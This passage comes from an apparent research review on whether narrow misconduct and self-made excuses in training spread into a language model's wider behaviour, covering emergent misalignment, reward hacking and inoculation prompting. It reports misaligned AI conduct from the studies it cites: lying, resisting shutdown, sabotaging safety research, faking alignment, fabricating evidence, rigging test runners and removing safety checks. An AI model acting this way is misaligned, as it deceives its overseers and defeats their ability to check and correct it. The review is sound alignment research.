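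But the sceptic's account goes too far if it treats the reasoning as having no effect on the answer. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the same trained models obeyed more often when the prompt had them start from the principles instead of their own preference. The preference was the same in both versions, so what the models wrote before answering must have affected the answer. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to make biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. In a discussion of the results, its researchers reported that the trained models did rely on their written reasoning to decide, though they could have learned to ignore it. Yong and Bach's sentence replacements also showed that an excuse can lower a model's internal assessment of harm.

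Most likely, training creates the preference, the preference leads to the excuse, and the excuse makes it easier for the model to violate a principle it would otherwise have followed. In that case, the excuse contributes to the violation even if the model is no better at making excuses than before. The sceptic's account also doesn't explain Yan and colleagues' finding that training on careless arithmetic made models more harmful without teaching them to prefer any answer.

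### Which lesson did the models learn?

Howe and Carroll's models made up new excuses to fit test principles they had never seen in training, so a strictly local habit of repeating a stock excuse doesn't explain the results. A habit of justifying describes the results better, though the evidence for it comes from questions much like the training questions. The untrained model may also have had this habit already, and training may only have given it more to justify.

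The results in *Thought Crime* suggest a change in the model's character more than an effort to justify its trained answers. Models trained on bad medical advice went on to lie and resist shutdown, and no single excuse about medicine would explain both behaviors.

None of the experiments shows that a model adopted a principle. In Howe and Carroll's choice questions, the excuses had no fixed moral premise for a model to apply elsewhere. The model that favoured certainty would cite payoff maximization to support the certain option if it had been given that principle. In the harmful requests, the excuse about illegal drugs does imply a general principle, that information is acceptable unless it explicitly promotes hate or harm toward someone. To test whether the model had adopted it, the researchers would have had to ask about someone else's conduct, such as a website that calmly explains how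 to buy illegal drugs and one that urges its readers to attack a neighbour. A model that had adopted the principle would become more lenient toward the first website only. Howe and Carroll instead measured whether the model followed its instructions, and a model can break an instruction without changing its verdicts on other people.

*Spillover model organism*, a small model published on Hugging Face, suggests a way to measure how far a principle spreads. Its developer, cds-jb, trained Qwen3-14B on 48 artificial documents that approve of an AI bending a minor guideline to get a user a clearly better result. The test questions move gradually away from that case, from small lies and elaborate deceptions told for a good cause to breaking the law and finally to harming a few people for the benefit of many. Each step keeps the premise that a good end can justify questionable means but makes it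 harder to accept.

Across 760 topics, the model gave the answer that fits the premise with an average probability of 0.32. The average was 0.26 for topics close to the training case and 0.14 for distant ones, so topics at a middle distance must have averaged more than 0.32. The developer expected a steady decline with distance, which these figures don't show. The published figures also omit results for the untrained Qwen3-14B, which may already approve of some well-meant lies, so we can't tell how much of the approval came from the documents. The documents stated the premise outright as something to endorse, whereas the retailer's assistant would have to learn it from excuses it wrote while selling warranties.

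## Does training on narrow misconduct change a model's wider moral outlook?

The model in *Thought Crime* that resisted shutdown after training on bad medical advice is an example of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident and reported it in 2025 in a paper that *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the assistant didn't mention. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

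The training examples contained bad code but no argument that writing it was acceptable, so misconduct can have this effect even without a rationalization.

### Bad code, bad advice and gamed scores

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested them on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only showed a desire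 for more power.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that copies of a model trained on wrong answers became misaligned regardless of the field, while copies trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

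The size of the effect varies considerably. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. Insecure code tends to have a weaker effect. When Golechha, Black and Bloom trained the open model Olmo 3 32B on it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), the model's average misalignment rate across several tests rose by only about 4 percentage points. The share of bad examples also matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only once three quarters of the mixture was insecure.

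Taylor and colleagues' "School of Reward Hacks" (2025) is closer to the warranty example because the misconduct is reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned models on simple invented conversations in which the assistant games the rule for scoring its answer. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The trained models also gamed new tasks, including more realistic ones and ones where the cheating was more serious. Some, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

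*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and can count a loss of ability as misconduct. Two models with the same rate may also behave quite differently. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports producing emergent misalignment but finding it very sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

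### Stated values and self-descriptions

Only ten of the 44 prompts in OpenAI's test ask for opinions or preferences. Most of the others invite harmful advice, so a high score is weak evidence of what a model would judge right or wrong. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) measured stated values more directly. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct versions of the same material.

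They measured harmful conduct by giving the models 320 provocative prompts and having a judge model score the most harmful of ten answers to each. They measured stated intentions with questions such as whether the model, when its actions might cause harm, would prefer to minimize the harm or accept it if that served its goals. The models also described themselves, for example as good or evil, and filled in a questionnaire on moral values such as care, equality and loyalty.

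The table gives averages over the three sizes. The first three measures run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The questionnaire runs from −0.5 to +0.5, where negative scores lean toward the original model's description of its own values and positive scores lean away from it.

| Measure | Before training | After wrong trivia | After wrong, then correct trivia | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
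| Harmful answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Harmful stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Moral questionnaire | −0.17 | +0.09 | −0.30 | −0.29 |

Training on wrong trivia answers shifted every measure in the same direction, including the values that the models endorsed. This is some of the best evidence that narrow training can shift a model's stated outlook. But a model trained on wrong answers may simply have learned to pick the wrong option, which is the harmful one on a question about avoiding harm. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models' self-descriptions may partly be a learned behaviour of this kind.

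The models' stated values also diverged from their conduct. After training on insecure code, the models gave much more harmful answers, yet their questionnaire scores moved further from a reversal of the original values. After retraining on correct trivia, they almost always stated harmless intentions. Those statements alone would suggest that the retraining had almost fully worked, but the two smaller models still gave quite harmful answers.

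None of the tests required the model to judge someone else's act, such as the doctor's omission or the boys' treatment of the dog. The model's statements about which values describe it are some evidence of how it would judge such cases, but they can't replace asking it to judge them.

### A character the model already knows

The leading explanation is the persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues. On this view, training on misconduct makes the assistant more like the bad characters that the network learned to write in pre-training. The account also covers cases with no moral content. For example, training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to write that the United States has 38 states. Both would be natural for a nineteenth-century writer.

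A strict form of this idea treats training as an update of probabilities. Suppose the network starts out almost certain that the assistant is honest and careful, but leaves a little room for a careless or malicious one. Each type gives subtly wrong answers at a different rate. By Bayes' rule, each wrong answer in the training data multiplies the probability of a character by that character's rate, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100 percent. With invented numbers:

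| Character | Rate of subtly wrong answers | At the start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 1% | 99% | 81% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Careless | 20% | 0.9% | 15% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 50% | 0.1% | 4% | 35% | 63% |

On this account, a model trained only on wrong answers about cars may take on a malicious character. That character would also give bad advice about money, so the change spreads to subjects that never came up in training. Marks and colleagues think the strict form of the account, in which post-training teaches a network nothing new, goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and expect that much more reinforcement learning could make the account less accurate.

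Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, then used it to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on the test prompts. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

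The "toxic persona" feature has the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal joking about an attack or the villain of a story. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned copies examined from the aligned ones. Several of the other strong features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, so some of these models may be closer to a sarcastic character than to a cruel one.

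Later work found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised the misalignment rate of open models to as much as 62 percent by strengthening a single feature. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. This answers the objection that the features could be a result of the training, since researchers find them only by looking at models that are already misaligned.

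The effect can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o copy that had learned to write insecure code on secure code instead. After about 120 examples, its misalignment had almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent misalignment. If so little training is enough, the original training probably changed which character was active more than it changed the model's knowledge of right and wrong.

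However, *An Emergent Mirage* found that seemingly instant recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses, and Vaugrante and colleagues' smaller models recovered only partly. The copy OpenAI retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code can remain after the wider misalignment is gone.

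### Or just closeness to the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalization and doesn't require the model to adopt an evil character. They used the original models' activations to measure how far each of 822 unrelated user prompts lay from the average training example. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to nearby prompts than to distant ones. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. These correlations were based on averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker.

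Rewriting the training data in a different format without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. If the model were inferring a character from what the assistant said, changing the format should have had a smaller effect.

To test the rival explanation directly, the researchers told models to act evil without fine-tuning them. On average, the harmfulness of these models' answers had almost no relationship with distance, which suggests that emergent misalignment differs from playing an evil character. But the models differed widely. In Olmo, the relationship was as strong with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

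The two accounts are also easier to combine than Li and colleagues suggest. Someone can be ruthless in business and kind at home, and a model could likewise learn a bad character that appears mostly in situations like the training examples. Their results do count against a switch to one evil character everywhere.

Their account makes the warranty experiment harder to interpret. A seller advising a customer resembles a doctor advising a patient more than it resembles a group of boys tormenting a dog. If the trained model became lenient toward the doctor and stayed harsh toward the boys, it might have adopted the principle that adults may decide for themselves, or the doctor question might just be closer to the training data. Comparing an adult patient with a small child would help separate these explanations, because the two questions can be almost identical in wording and setting. The model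 should be about equally lenient in both cases if the cause is similarity to the training data, but lenient only in the adult's case if it adopted the principle.

### Misconduct that earns a reward

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but the retailer's assistant is trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning by having a grader reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers about law, health and cars, or for insecure code. The models again became broadly misaligned, and more so if they had never had safety training. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a set of written examples, so this result suggests that training can easily produce a bad character. The models' chains of thought sometimes mentioned such a character, for example a "bad boy persona".

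Rewarding an answer because it is wrong is artificial. In practice, the usual danger is reward hacking. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of its programming tasks. It scored zero for misalignment on the main test, but it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

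In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader change. They trained models in programming environments from the company's real training process, some of which allowed cheating. The models first learned about ways to cheat from either a prompt or artificial documents added to their training. The models that started cheating also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' goals.

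Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with two Olmo 3 models and two versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks in detail and told the model not to use them, though hacking still earned the reward. In the other, the models had learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 artificial documents. All four models learned to hack in the first setting, but only the Olmo models did in the second.

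Misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. The run with the highest rate from documents alone averaged 12.8 percent across six tests, but one test accounted for about five sixths of that. In that test, the model is a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading if regulators catch one more human manager breaking the rules. The model fabricated evidence against a colleague in 65 percent of trials. It gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of direct questions taken from Betley and colleagues, and to 5.5 percent of another set of questions about alignment. Even in the clearest case, then, the model's behavior changed mainly in one situation, and its stated outlook stayed mostly normal.

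Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and described the possible hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose when the model started hacking. It stayed low in runs where the model never learned to hack and when they removed the opportunities to hack, so training on programming problems doesn't explain the increase.

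In a further test, Jose and Stastny trained a model on artificial documents that linked reward hacking with specific ethical stances. When the model then learned to hack, it showed those stances. This result comes closest to showing that rewarded conduct can change a model's moral views, and it suggests that the direction of the change depends on what the model already associates with the conduct. The effect of the warranty training might depend on how the text the model learned from portrays people who sell needless warranties.

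Two researchers on the MATS fellowship, an AI safety training programme, got a very different result in 2026. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a wide range of programming tasks on which they could cheat. The models found many hacks by themselves, without being told about any in documents or prompts. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new tasks. But they showed almost no new misalignment on tests of character or on the six tests from Anthropic's study. Kimi sometimes misbehaved on one test, but it had done so before the training too.

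| Experiment | Models | How the models learned about hacks | Misalignment beyond hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or prompt | Broad and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents, prompt or both | Inconsistent, mostly in two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, or documents and prompt | Clear increase |
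| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini | During training | None on the main test, but more deception |
| MATS researchers | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | During training | Almost none |

### Why do the results conflict?

The table suggests that telling a model about the hacks beforehand might affect whether it becomes misaligned. The MATS researchers propose that documents about reward hacking could lead a model to treat many separate tricks as a single trait, which it may associate with malicious characters. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone made two of their four models more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. But the documents aren't necessary, because Anthropic's models and Llama also became misaligned when they were told about the hacks only in a prompt. The prompt might have a similar effect, since it too presents the tricks as examples of one thing.

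The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS-120b showed very little additional misalignment in the British experiment when it learned about the hacks from the prompt, so the two studies' results agree for the one model they both tested. However, both GPT-OSS and Kimi did become misaligned when the MATS researchers fine-tuned them on examples of misconduct. A commenter suggested that models already heavily trained in reasoning may be harder to change by reinforcement learning. That fits the results for GPT-OSS, Kimi and o3-mini, though these models differ from Llama and Olmo in many other ways.

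The variety of hacks is another possible explanation. Earlier experiments rewarded a few tricks that worked every time, whereas the MATS tasks required many different ones. The MATS researchers suspect that their models learned a collection of techniques rather than a general identity as a cheat. This is roughly the opposite of the toy model in *Physics of RL*, in which more varied training favours a general pattern over specialised habits. The MATS researchers admit that their explanation is hard to distinguish from insufficient training.

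Another explanation is that pre-training text now contains many accounts of programming assistants that cheat on tests but are otherwise friendly, so a model that starts cheating may come to resemble them rather than a villain. Another commenter suggested that Claude's character is more consistent across situations than other models', which would make any change in it spread further.

Finally, the published record may exaggerate the effect. According to a commenter, several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding hacks failed, and nobody published them. The tests also differ. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders sometimes counted confused or meaningless answers from open models as misaligned, so they used a stricter grader instead. No experiment has yet varied the model, the documents and the range of hacks separately, so how much each contributes is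 unknown.

### Cheating without an excuse

Neither the insecure code nor the wrong trivia came with an excuse. Some of the subtly wrong advice may sound responsible, but it includes no defense of giving wrong advice. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the models could write freely before acting, and they often wrote an admission. GPT-OSS, for example, often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought before cheating. A rationalization would have presented the cheating as justified, for instance by claiming that the tests were unfair.

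GPT-OSS showed almost no misalignment outside tasks where it could cheat, although openly admitting to cheating might seem a sign of worse character than making excuses for it. The admission may have kept the habit separate from the model's other values, since a model can describe an act as cheating and still judge cheating wrong. But the MATS researchers didn't compare this model with a version that made excuses, and several other factors could explain why their result differs from Anthropic's.

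## Does a justification limit the spread of misconduct or help it?

If GPT-OSS had explained why cheating was acceptable instead of writing "let's cheat", its misconduct might have spread further or even less, depending on what training taught it.

If training teaches a character, an excuse that makes the misconduct look acceptable should limit its spread, since a decent agent with that excuse might do the same. But if training teaches principles, the model learns the excuse's premise and can apply it to new cases, so the excuse should help the misconduct spread.

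Suppose two copies of the retailer's assistant are trained on the same warranty sales, one with the excuse and one without it. The table shows how the first copy's verdicts should differ from the second's.

| Later case | If training teaches character | If training teaches principles |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who leaves out a side effect | Less lenient | More lenient |
| Boys who torment a dog | Less lenient | No difference |

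Training could do both. The effects might then cancel out in the doctor's case, but the copy with the excuse would still judge the boys more harshly. Most experiments so far concern the prediction about character, and they measure misconduct far more often than moral verdicts.

### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues tested the effect of a justification in their original work on emergent misalignment. They kept the assistant's insecure programs but changed the users' messages so that each user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because the assistant's behaviour no longer implied malice.

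A justification could limit the spread of misconduct if training works like updating the probabilities of the different characters a model might adopt. A careful assistant almost never adds a security hole unasked, but any helpful assistant will write one for a teacher who wants an example. If honest, careless and malicious characters would all comply with the teacher's request 95 percent of the time, each training example multiplies their probabilities by the same number, which leaves them unchanged after rescaling.

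In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. The users' requests varied in wording and purpose, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting applies this idea to training. The developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the misconduct, then removes it before using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on three kinds of narrow misconduct with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After the researchers removed the prompt, the models showed much less emergent misalignment than models trained without it, but they still engaged in the narrow misconduct they had learned.

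That prompt gives the assistant an outside reason for the bad code without justifying it, much like the $20 that Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to lie. Bad code written under instructions to be evil is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves without them. So an excuse may limit the spread of misconduct even if it doesn't make the act morally acceptable, as long as it attributes the act to something other than the assistant's own character.

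MacDiarmid and colleagues also used the method in their reinforcement learning experiment at Anthropic. In one version, they told the model, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity," and explained that this would help the company understand its training environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

The explicit invitation taught the model to hack more often. But a much milder sentence, which called the request unusual because "your task is just to make the grading script pass", limited the misalignment just as well. Anthropic compares this to a party game in which players have to lie, so a friend's lies during the game are little evidence about their ethics. The company has begun using the method to train Claude.

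Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit in Llama 3.3 70B. With a prompt that described hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, the model learned to hack but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, though most of those models showed little misalignment to reduce.

### Training under a more permissive prompt

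The inoculation experiments with fine-tuning use existing training examples. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a related method that trains a model on its own responses. The model first answers under a prompt that is neutral or discourages misconduct. The developers score the answers as usual, then train the model on them under a more permissive prompt. This is the reverse of the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues in which honest programs taught GPT-4o-mini to hack.

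In one test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task, and a judge picked the best according to a rule that was easy to game, such as counting keywords. Ordinary training on the chosen answers increased gaming. When the training prompt suggested that the model overfit its answer to the scoring rule "for fun", gaming fell below its original level. Using the same prompt to generate the answers and to train on them increased gaming, regardless of what the prompt said about cheating. A training prompt on an irrelevant subject didn't help, so the meaning of the permission seems to matter.

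Another test used a lie detector that missed 30 percent of lies, so reinforcement learning rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for the lies it missed. Models trained with the more permissive prompt deceived less and did better on a score that gave no credit for deception. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, the more permissive prompt was no longer an improvement. Deception fell from 11.2 percent before training to 4.4 percent with ordinary training and 6.0 percent with the more permissive prompt.

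The method may also teach a model to ignore instructions. In one version, every training prompt told Llama to lie, but only a quarter of its answers were deceptive at the start of training. The tests measured only the kinds of gaming and deception the models had trained on, so they don't show whether the permission affected the models' wider moral outlook.

### When the prompt comes back

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment from fine-tuning, but notes that restoring or rephrasing the prompt can bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues studied this problem in detail.

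The researchers put each standard question inside a message about preparing materials for a class, which said the request was for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version of the insecure code now gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. With the same message, the rate stayed near zero for GPT-4.1 trained on secure code, so the message alone doesn't explain the result. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3 percent of the time.

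Models trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt misbehaved under much more innocent prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to 1 percent or less in seven of ten runs. But restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the Hitler persona too. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect.

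Anthropic's models trained on their own responses, while these models trained on text written by others. To test whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write wrong answers to trivia questions. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", to make the text differ slightly from the model's normal output, and trained GPT-4.1 on the rest. With the instruction restored, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. Prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

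A prompt saying that the assistant's only task in this exercise is to close the sale might keep the retailer's warranty training from affecting ordinary conversations. But the assistant could still become careless with patients if a clinic's instructions mentioned closing a sale. Asking the doctor question under a blank prompt would not reveal this.

### How much does the meaning matter?

Removing the inoculation prompt also makes the test less like the training, which could reduce misalignment by itself. Two researchers examined this in 2026 by repeating and extending seven inoculation experiments. They included irrelevant prompts, such as one stating that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

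The researchers also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings of it. Most of the benefit then disappeared in the experiments on insecure code, bad medical advice and reward hacking. If the benefit came from the meaning of the permission, the rewordings should have worked about as well as the fixed prompt. The researchers conclude that part of the reported effect comes from the change of prompt, but they can't say how much. They generally trained only one model per setting, and their models were weaker than those in the original experiments.

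Inoculation can also work by leaving the model less to learn. In the simplest case, where the model chooses between two responses, fine-tuning pushes up the logit of the target response in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model writes insecure code 2 percent of the time, this factor is 0.98. If an instruction raises the rate to 90 percent, the factor falls to 0.10, and the push is about a tenth as strong. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found support for this. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the less the model tended to learn to show that trait without the prompt.

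Their tests with harmless traits also show that the method can suppress traits other than the one prompted for. When the training responses were both playful and brief, prompting for brevity kept the model from becoming brief but let it learn to be playful. But when the responses were playful and empathetic, prompting for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Anthropic's models did learn to hack, so their prompts can't have worked only by leaving the models nothing to learn. The requests that gave teaching as the reason for wanting insecure code varied in wording, yet they limited misalignment on ordinary questions. The meaning of a justification probably matters in some experiments, but the usual before-and-after comparison exaggerates how much.

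If hacking spreads to other misconduct because it is a sign of a bad agent, hacking despite an emphatic prohibition should spread further. The MATS researchers tested this on a model that had already learned to hack. They gave it a new prompt that described gaming the tests as "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The hacking dropped briefly, then recovered. After about 50 more training steps, the model hacked slightly more on one test but showed essentially no change in broader misalignment.

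This counts somewhat against the prediction about character. However, the model's reasoning never mentioned the prohibition, so it may have learned to ignore that text rather than defy it. These models also showed almost no broad misalignment without the prohibition, and because they are hard to change in this way, they are a poor test of what makes the change larger.

### A permission that the model carries with it

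A justification that a model has been trained to believe stays with it when the prompt changes. Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama that reward hacking is acceptable before it learned to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model then described hacking favourably, defended that view in debates and judged its own hacks more leniently.

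None of this limited the spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment after learning to hack. Five models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Some of the difference was present before the reinforcement learning, mainly on one test, but the models trained on the documents still scored higher when that test was excluded. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misconduct while teaching the model to speak well of hacking.

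A model approved of its conduct more than before, and the conduct still spread further, which is a reason for caution about measuring changes in a model's moral views by asking for them. But giving permission early can sometimes limit the spread. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that preparing models in an intermediate training stage reduced misalignment after they later learned to give risky advice. The rate fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions close to that training and from 0.41 to 0.17 on others. This experiment used fine-tuning on advice, whereas Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning on code, and either difference could explain the contrasting results.

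Jose and Stastny's other documents, which linked reward hacking to an ethical stance, offer some support for the prediction about principles. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. The share of consequentialist reasons the model gave in moral dilemmas rose substantially only when the model had both read these documents and learned to hack. But the documents described what reward hackers are like, so the model may have taken on that character instead of adopting a premise that excused its hacking.

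### An excuse the model writes itself

In the teaching and inoculation experiments, the prompt supplied a justification that was true in context. The user had asked for insecure code, and Anthropic had told the model to make the script pass. A rationalization instead comes from the model and is false or strained. For example, the kettle buyer never asked the retailer's assistant to let adults make their own mistakes.

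That difference could reverse the prediction about character, because a poor excuse may be stronger evidence of bad character than the sale alone. Suppose a decent seller would defend selling a useless warranty by appealing to the customer's freedom 1 percent of the time, and a self-serving seller would do so 30 percent of the time. Each such response in training would then multiply the odds of the self-serving character by 30.

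A developer also can't remove a self-written excuse as easily as a prompt. Let x be a customer's question, e the excuse and y the bad recommendation. The probability that the assistant produces both is

p_θ(e, y | x) = p_θ(e | x) × p_θ(y | x, e)

With inoculation, the developer supplies the permission, so training affects only how the model responds to it. If the model writes the excuse itself and training covers the whole response, a reward can make the model both more likely to write the excuse and more likely to misbehave after writing it. Suppose the trained assistant gives bad medical advice 12 percent of the time after writing its excuse and never otherwise. If it writes the excuse in half of its medical conversations, 6 percent of its medical answers will be bad. The excuse could keep the misconduct from becoming part of the assistant's general character but still spread it to any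 situation where the assistant thinks the excuse applies.

There are hints that models give themselves permission to misbehave. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, beyond what the task describes, and they found that it became more common during training. In alignment tests, for example, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

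One author remarked in a forum discussion that, when this model took misaligned actions, its reasoning often showed "almost a self-inoculation prompting like effect". Another forum comment describes a model that talked itself into misaligned actions by reasoning at length that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. Such an excuse presents the misconduct as what the task calls for, as Anthropic's prompts did, but here the model made up the excuse itself.

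Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a villainous character in the model's reasoning, and no misaligned answers in the subset of Anthropic's tests they ran. Self-inoculation would produce these results. But the model rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this training, so there was little rewarded misconduct to spread. They also had no comparison model that took the same actions without making excuses.

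Dubiński and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison in another experiment with wrong trivia answers. Qwen3-32B generated reasoning before each answer, typically including a statement that the user wanted an incorrect one. Dubiński's team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on either the reasoning and answers or the answers alone, then restored the instruction to answer wrongly. Misalignment was 3.1 percent after training with the reasoning and 6.3 percent after training without it. Training on a separate set of answers, which Qwen had generated without reasoning, led to 18.4 percent misalignment, but those answers may have differed in other ways. The researchers describe the reasoning as an implicit form of inoculation.

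This suggests that a reason in the chain of thought can limit the spread of misconduct, as a prompt does. However, another model wrote the reason, and the reason was true because the prompt had asked for wrong answers. The test also ran with reasoning switched off, which made it less like the training of the model that had learned from full reasoning. This difference could explain some of that model's advantage.

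In an experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, models wrote their own strained excuses. The researchers taught copies of the small open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the copies and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 120 training steps, the original gave harmful answers to 92 percent of these requests, and the copies did so for 85 to 91 percent. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the copies argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original argued this way in only 34 percent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

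The models that made more excuses did not become worse overall. Extreme misalignment on standard questions stayed at or below 0.5 percent for all of them. Lying under pressure increased in the original model but hardly at all in the copies with rules. In simulated office work, where a model could leak confidential documents, every model took harmful actions more often than before. The result for lying fits the idea that excuses limit the spread of misconduct, but the copies had also been trained extensively in honesty, which is a simpler explanation.

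The excuses also did not work like adopted principles. A model that had concluded that small weapons don't count as serious harm should have answered the same request when it was stated plainly, but the models kept refusing plain requests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training penalized helpful answers to plain harmful requests and so taught the models to apply any such principle only to maths problems.

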